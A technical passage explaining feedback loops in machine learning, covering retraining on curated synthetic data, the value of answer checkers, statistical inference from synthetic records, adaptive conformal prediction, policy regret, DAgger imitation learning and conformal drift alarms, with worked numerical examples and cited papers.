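People rarely publish everything a model produces. Image generators often offer several versions of a picture, and users keep the one they like. If users keep an output x with probability w(x), and the next model matches the distribution of kept outputs exactly, its distribution is proportional to the old one multiplied by w(x). After t such rounds, it is proportional to the original distribution multiplied by w(x)ᵗ.

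Suppose a model draws 60% of its pictures in style A, 30% in style B and 10% in style C, and users keep 50% of the pictures in style A, 60% of those in B and 80% of those in C. After ten rounds of retraining on the kept pictures, about 82% of the model's pictures are in style C and fewer than 5% are in style A, even though users kept half of the style A pictures in each round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result, in which retraining on curated data maximises the expected reward.

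Fresh real data counteract the concentration. If half of every training set is fresh data with the original mix of styles, the shares settle at about 53%, 31% and 16%.

A check on image quality may miss a shift in what a model generates. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the class that the simulated users liked best, and the images did not get noticeably worse. In the same paper, simulated malicious users chose pictures to steer the model away from what others wanted, and adding a limited amount of real data did not stop them.

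People's preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which the pictures people see change what they like, and therefore which pictures they keep for the next round of training. The optimisation target then depends on the model's own history, as it did for the news recommender that changed its users' interests.

### What a checker adds

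Selecting among a model's outputs can produce data more accurate than the model that generated them if the checker making the selection has information that the model lacks. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 87%, are correct. A checker that accepted answers at random would leave the figure at 40%.

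*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested training on synthetic data with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned arithmetic. A model trained on ten million unchecked synthetic examples, 50 times the size of the original training set, performed worse than the model that had generated them. When a perfect checker selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. On a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means a perfect checker, the break-even point was around 0.6, so even a fairly poor checker could help.

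An imperfect checker also passes on its own errors. Suppose a model estimates a mean from 100 real points with a standard deviation of 1, so its typical error is 0.1. A checker tends to keep synthetic points close to its own estimate of the mean. With plenty of synthetic data, each round moves the model's mean closer to the checker's. If the checker's estimate is off by 0.05, the process usually helps in the long run. If the estimate is off by 0.3, the process usually does harm, although the first few rounds may help when the two errors have opposite signs, because the model's mean passes the true value on its way to the checker's. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this trade-off in linear regression and finds that the benefit depends on the checker's bias, how strictly it selects, and the number of synthetic points.

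Self-training of language models is easiest to justify in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can reject wrong answers, however plausible they look. Even with a perfect checker, the accepted answers overrepresent easy problems. If half the problems are easy and the model solves 90% of those but only 10% of the hard ones, 90% of the accepted answers are to easy problems. The developer can compensate by sampling more attempts at hard problems, since 22 independent attempts at a 10% success rate give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. More attempts don't help with a problem the model never solves, however. As with the language-model router, what the next model learns depends on what the current one tries.

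### What an interval computed from synthetic data covers

Hospitals sometimes want to share synthetic records to protect patients' privacy. Suppose a hospital fits a model to the blood pressures of 1,000 patients, which have a standard deviation of 20 points, and releases 100,000 synthetic values. The usual 95% confidence interval computed from the synthetic values is their average plus or minus 0.12 points. This interval covers the fitted model's mean 95% of the time, but it covers the patient population's mean only about 15% of the time because it ignores the error in the fit.

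An analyst who knows the number of real patients can correct this. If there are n real and m synthetic values, and the model reproduces the real average, the variance of the synthetic average is σ²(1/n + 1/m). In the example, the interval's half-width should be 1.25 points instead of 0.12. If the hospital releases as many synthetic records as it has patients, the variance is twice what the usual formula gives, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true average about 83% of the time. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites earlier work by Awan and Cai showing that this doubling holds in large samples for many fitted statistical models.

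Pooling data from several rounds causes a similar error. If 100 real values are pooled with nine synthetic sets of 100, each drawn from a model fitted to all the data so far, the formula for 1,000 independent values gives a standard error of 0.032σ for the mean. The true standard error is 0.124σ, so a nominal 95% interval covers the original distribution's mean only about 38% of the time.

The correction for sample size doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Suppose 10% of patients have diabetes, 30% have high blood pressure, and 6% have both, but the hospital's model treats the two conditions as independent. About 3% of the synthetic patients will have both. The usual interval from 100,000 synthetic records is 2.9% to 3.1%, and allowing for the 1,000 real patients widens it to about 1.9% to 4.1%, which still excludes the true 6%. The hospital could find the error only by comparing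 the synthetic records with the real ones.

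## What can be guaranteed when nobody can model the loop?

The protein laboratory can compute its weights only if it knows the rule that picked each protein, and the lender's stepwise thresholds depend on a limit to how strongly applicants respond. Some guarantees need neither condition because they hold for every sequence of data, including one in which each outcome reacts to the last prediction. However, they apply to averages over many rounds and provide little assurance about any single round.

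### Widening after a miss, narrowing after a hit

Ordinary conformal prediction uses a fixed permitted failure rate α. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace it with a level that changes after every round:

new level = old level + g × (α − miss).

Here g is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A lower level gives a wider set. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. If the level falls below 0, the next set contains every possible label, and if it rises above 1, the next set is empty.

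The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The level always stays between −g and 1 + g. Below 0, the next set can't miss, so the level rises. Above 1, the next set must miss, so the level falls. No single change is as large as g.
2. The changes add up, so after T rounds the level has moved by g × (αT − number of misses).
3. From a starting level a, it can have moved by at most max(a, 1−a) + g. Dividing by gT gives

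|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(a, 1−a) + g) / (gT).

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the bound is 0.091 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0091 after 10,000. The active-learning experiments in which this method lost coverage ran for only 70 rounds, and at that length the bound is 1.3, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The proof involves no probability, so it still holds when there is a feedback loop. But it requires the true label after every round. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the learner sees the label only if the prediction set contained it.

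The method can do much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès used it with step size g = 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. For the first 500 trading days, the bound allows a miss rate of up to 46%, but coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected if each interval missed independently with probability 10%. It did so even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals with a fixed level failed. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the interval widths fluctuate more.

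### Correct on average and useless every day

A forecaster can reach 90% coverage without looking at the data by predicting the set of all labels in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. No method can do better against an opponent who sees each prediction set and then picks a label outside it whenever one exists. Only the full set can then be right, so any method with 90% coverage must predict it at least 90% of the time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that even without an opponent, adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size returns empty or full sets infinitely often. With steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the method keeps a long-run coverage guarantee and converges to the right threshold on i.i.d. data.

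Stricter definitions of coverage rule out the trick. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) requires 90% coverage among the cases that receive the same threshold, as well as within each group of people. The trick fails because its coverage is 100% when the answer is "anything" and 0% when it is "nothing". *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) achieves the same kind of coverage on arbitrary sequences. The error for a threshold used n times shrinks roughly like 1/√n, which is the best possible rate.

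*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses another test, which adds up the gaps between each set's true probability of containing the label and 90%. The trick is off by 10 percentage points nine times in ten and by 90 points otherwise, so its average gap is 18 points per round.

A third test penalises thresholds according to their distance from the one that would just have covered the label. For 90% coverage, this pinball loss weights a shortfall nine times as heavily as an excess. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) points out that the trick can do badly on this measure even with simple data. But a low loss doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose the required threshold is always 0.5 and the forecaster uses 0.5 − 1/t in round t. The average loss shrinks to zero, yet every set misses the label. In *The Relationship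 between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) prove that, if the data aren't too concentrated around particular values, having the right coverage at each threshold used is equivalent to having a loss close to the best possible for each of those thresholds separately.

Forcing average coverage to be right can also make individual intervals worse. Over a million i.i.d. rounds, a forecaster whose intervals each had exactly 90% coverage would miss about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with g = 0.01 must stay within 91 misses of 100,000, so it has to offset chance variation by making some intervals too wide or too narrow.

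*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the permitted error in average coverage over T rounds shrinks like 1/√T or more slowly, a method can stay within that limit on every sequence and still learn from i.i.d. data at the same rate as ordinary conformal prediction. If the limit shrinks faster, learning is necessarily slower. The paper's method uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the next round could break the limit. If one more miss would break it, the method outputs the set of all possible answers, and if one more hit would, it outputs the empty set. In simulations of 250,000 i.i.d. rounds, its sets were closer to the ideal ones than those of adaptive conformal inference under the same limit. On hostile data, it may still have to output these two uninformative sets often.

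A method also cannot always have both short intervals and the right coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have covered 90% of the same data. Any method that keeps its average interval length within a given multiple of that interval's length must miss too often on some sequences. The excess misses grow with the logarithm of the range of possible widths.

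### What would the rival have caused?

Srinivas's benchmark is a fixed choice judged on the data the learner recorded. Regret in online learning is the same kind of comparison, because it is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice on the same data. If the data don't react to the learner, regret is what the learner lost by not making that choice from the start, but if they do react, that choice would have produced different data.

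Suppose a shop sets its price each day. A discount always earns £40. Full price earns £100 if the shop also charged full price the day before, but nothing after a discount, because customers wait for the next discount. A shop that discounts every day has no regret, since switching to full price on any one day would have earned nothing. But always charging full price would have earned it £60 a day more.

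Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture this difference. If fₜ gives the loss in round t as a function of all the choices so far, the two definitions are:

- regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)
- policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Both use expected losses when the learner chooses at random. Stackelberg regret makes a similar correction for applicants who respond only to the current rule, while policy regret allows responses to the whole history.

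No algorithm can keep policy regret small in every environment. Suppose one of two options permanently drives away all the users, and the learner can't tell in advance which one. If it picks that option in the first round, it loses every later round. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because both options do equally badly once the users have gone.

An algorithm can keep policy regret small if the environment responds only to its last m choices. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm, hold each of its choices for a block of rounds, and give it only the average loss over the block. If the shop holds each price for a week, a full-price week earns at least £600 and a discount week £280, so the algorithm can learn which price is better. With a fixed number of options, policy regret over T rounds then grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. Ignoring constants,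 that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that a learner with low ordinary regret can achieve approximate stability under feedback by picking one of its past models at random for each prediction. This means that no single model would do much better on the data that the random mixture produces. The result holds however people respond, so it covers cases in which no single model is stable.

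However, a stable forecast may be undesirable. If the hospital that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 50% retrains on all its past data, its forecast settles near 50% and about half the patients die. Treating everyone would have cut deaths to 5%. Regret is still low, because no fixed forecast would have been much more accurate on the hospital's records.

### A copied driver leaves the road

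Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a model on recordings of the expert to predict the expert's action in each situation. But once the model drives, its actions determine the situations it encounters next, and a small steering error can lead to a position the expert was never in.

Suppose the model errs with probability 0.001 per step in familiar situations, and after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. On average, it makes 4.9 errors in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. If errors didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows more generally that if a policy has error rate ε in the expert's situations and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over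 T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels where the learner goes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

At least one of the resulting policies has a total cost that exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, uTε is 5, while T²ε is 1,000.

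Ordinary regret is enough here because the goal is a policy that performs well on the data it causes. Low regret means the learner's policies, each judged on its own path, do nearly as well on average as the best single policy does on those same paths. If that single policy is accurate, at least one of the learner's policies must also be accurate on its own path.

The bound therefore assumes that some available policy can imitate the expert well in all these situations. It also assumes a learning method with low regret, enough rounds of driving, and an expert who can label any situation. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T.

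Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. More laps of expert driving did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from errors. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In handwriting recognition, where the only feedback was the previously predicted letter, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

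Foster, Block and Misra later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that behaviour cloning need not suffer quadratic growth. They analyse training that maximises the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. If the expert is deterministic and the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, the chance of departing from that policy anywhere on a drive shrinks like 1/n with n demonstrations. When the same rule applies at every step, this chance doesn't grow with the length of the drive, T. A departure adds at most T to the total penalty, so the expected penalty grows only linearly with T. Quadratic growth can remain if each step needs its own rule or if the expert acts randomly.

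Querying the expert on the learner's own path becomes useful again when the expert is noisy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose action is sometimes replaced by noise, where the goal is to match the clean expert. With a 10% chance of noise per step, only 0.5% of 50-step demonstrations are noise-free. They prove that the number of recorded demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the learner can query the noisy expert on its own path, the growth is only polynomial. Their version of this approach also beat behaviour cloning when a language model learned mathematical reasoning from a noisy teacher.

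Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be harder still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with time even when the expert and the learned policy are both simple. Behaviour cloning can avoid this if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. Otherwise, somebody may have to supply corrections. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that labelling every situation takes a lot of expert effort. Some variants of DAgger therefore let the robot ask for help only when needed, or let a person take over.

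### What an alarm can prove

An operator who can't rule out a harmful change can still watch for one. A conformal test martingale does this by ranking each new prediction error among the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, the share p of errors larger than the new one (with ties broken at random) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of earlier values of p.

A gambler can bet against this, for instance by multiplying their money by 1.5 − p each round. The multiplier averages 1 if the data are exchangeable, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1%. If new errors consistently rank in the largest fifth, each one multiplies the money by at least 1.3, so 18 in a row are enough to turn £1 into £100 and raise an alarm.

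This bet wins only when errors are unusually large. Standard versions also bet on unusually small errors, so they can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a shift towards patients whose outcomes are easier to predict. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights the ranks to correct for covariate shift, estimating the weights as data arrive. A separate monitor tracks only the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor does not, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. On three datasets, the method detected such changes after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked the miss rate directly. Both methods had a false-alarm limit of 1%.

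An alarm is strong evidence against the assumptions being tested, but it doesn't prove that the model has become harmful. If the weights are estimated, the alarm may only mean that they are wrong. The 1% limit also requires that each new point depend on the earlier data but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction, after finding a counterexample with three observations. The condition fails if people respond to the latest prediction, as the property sellers did when they set their prices by the last published figure.

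The absence of an alarm proves less than an alarm does. A monitor of prediction errors needs labels, so it can't detect mistakes about loan applicants the lender rejected. In the urn model of policing, the record of discoveries is exchangeable, so a standard monitor of that record has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding an alarm, however misleading the record is.
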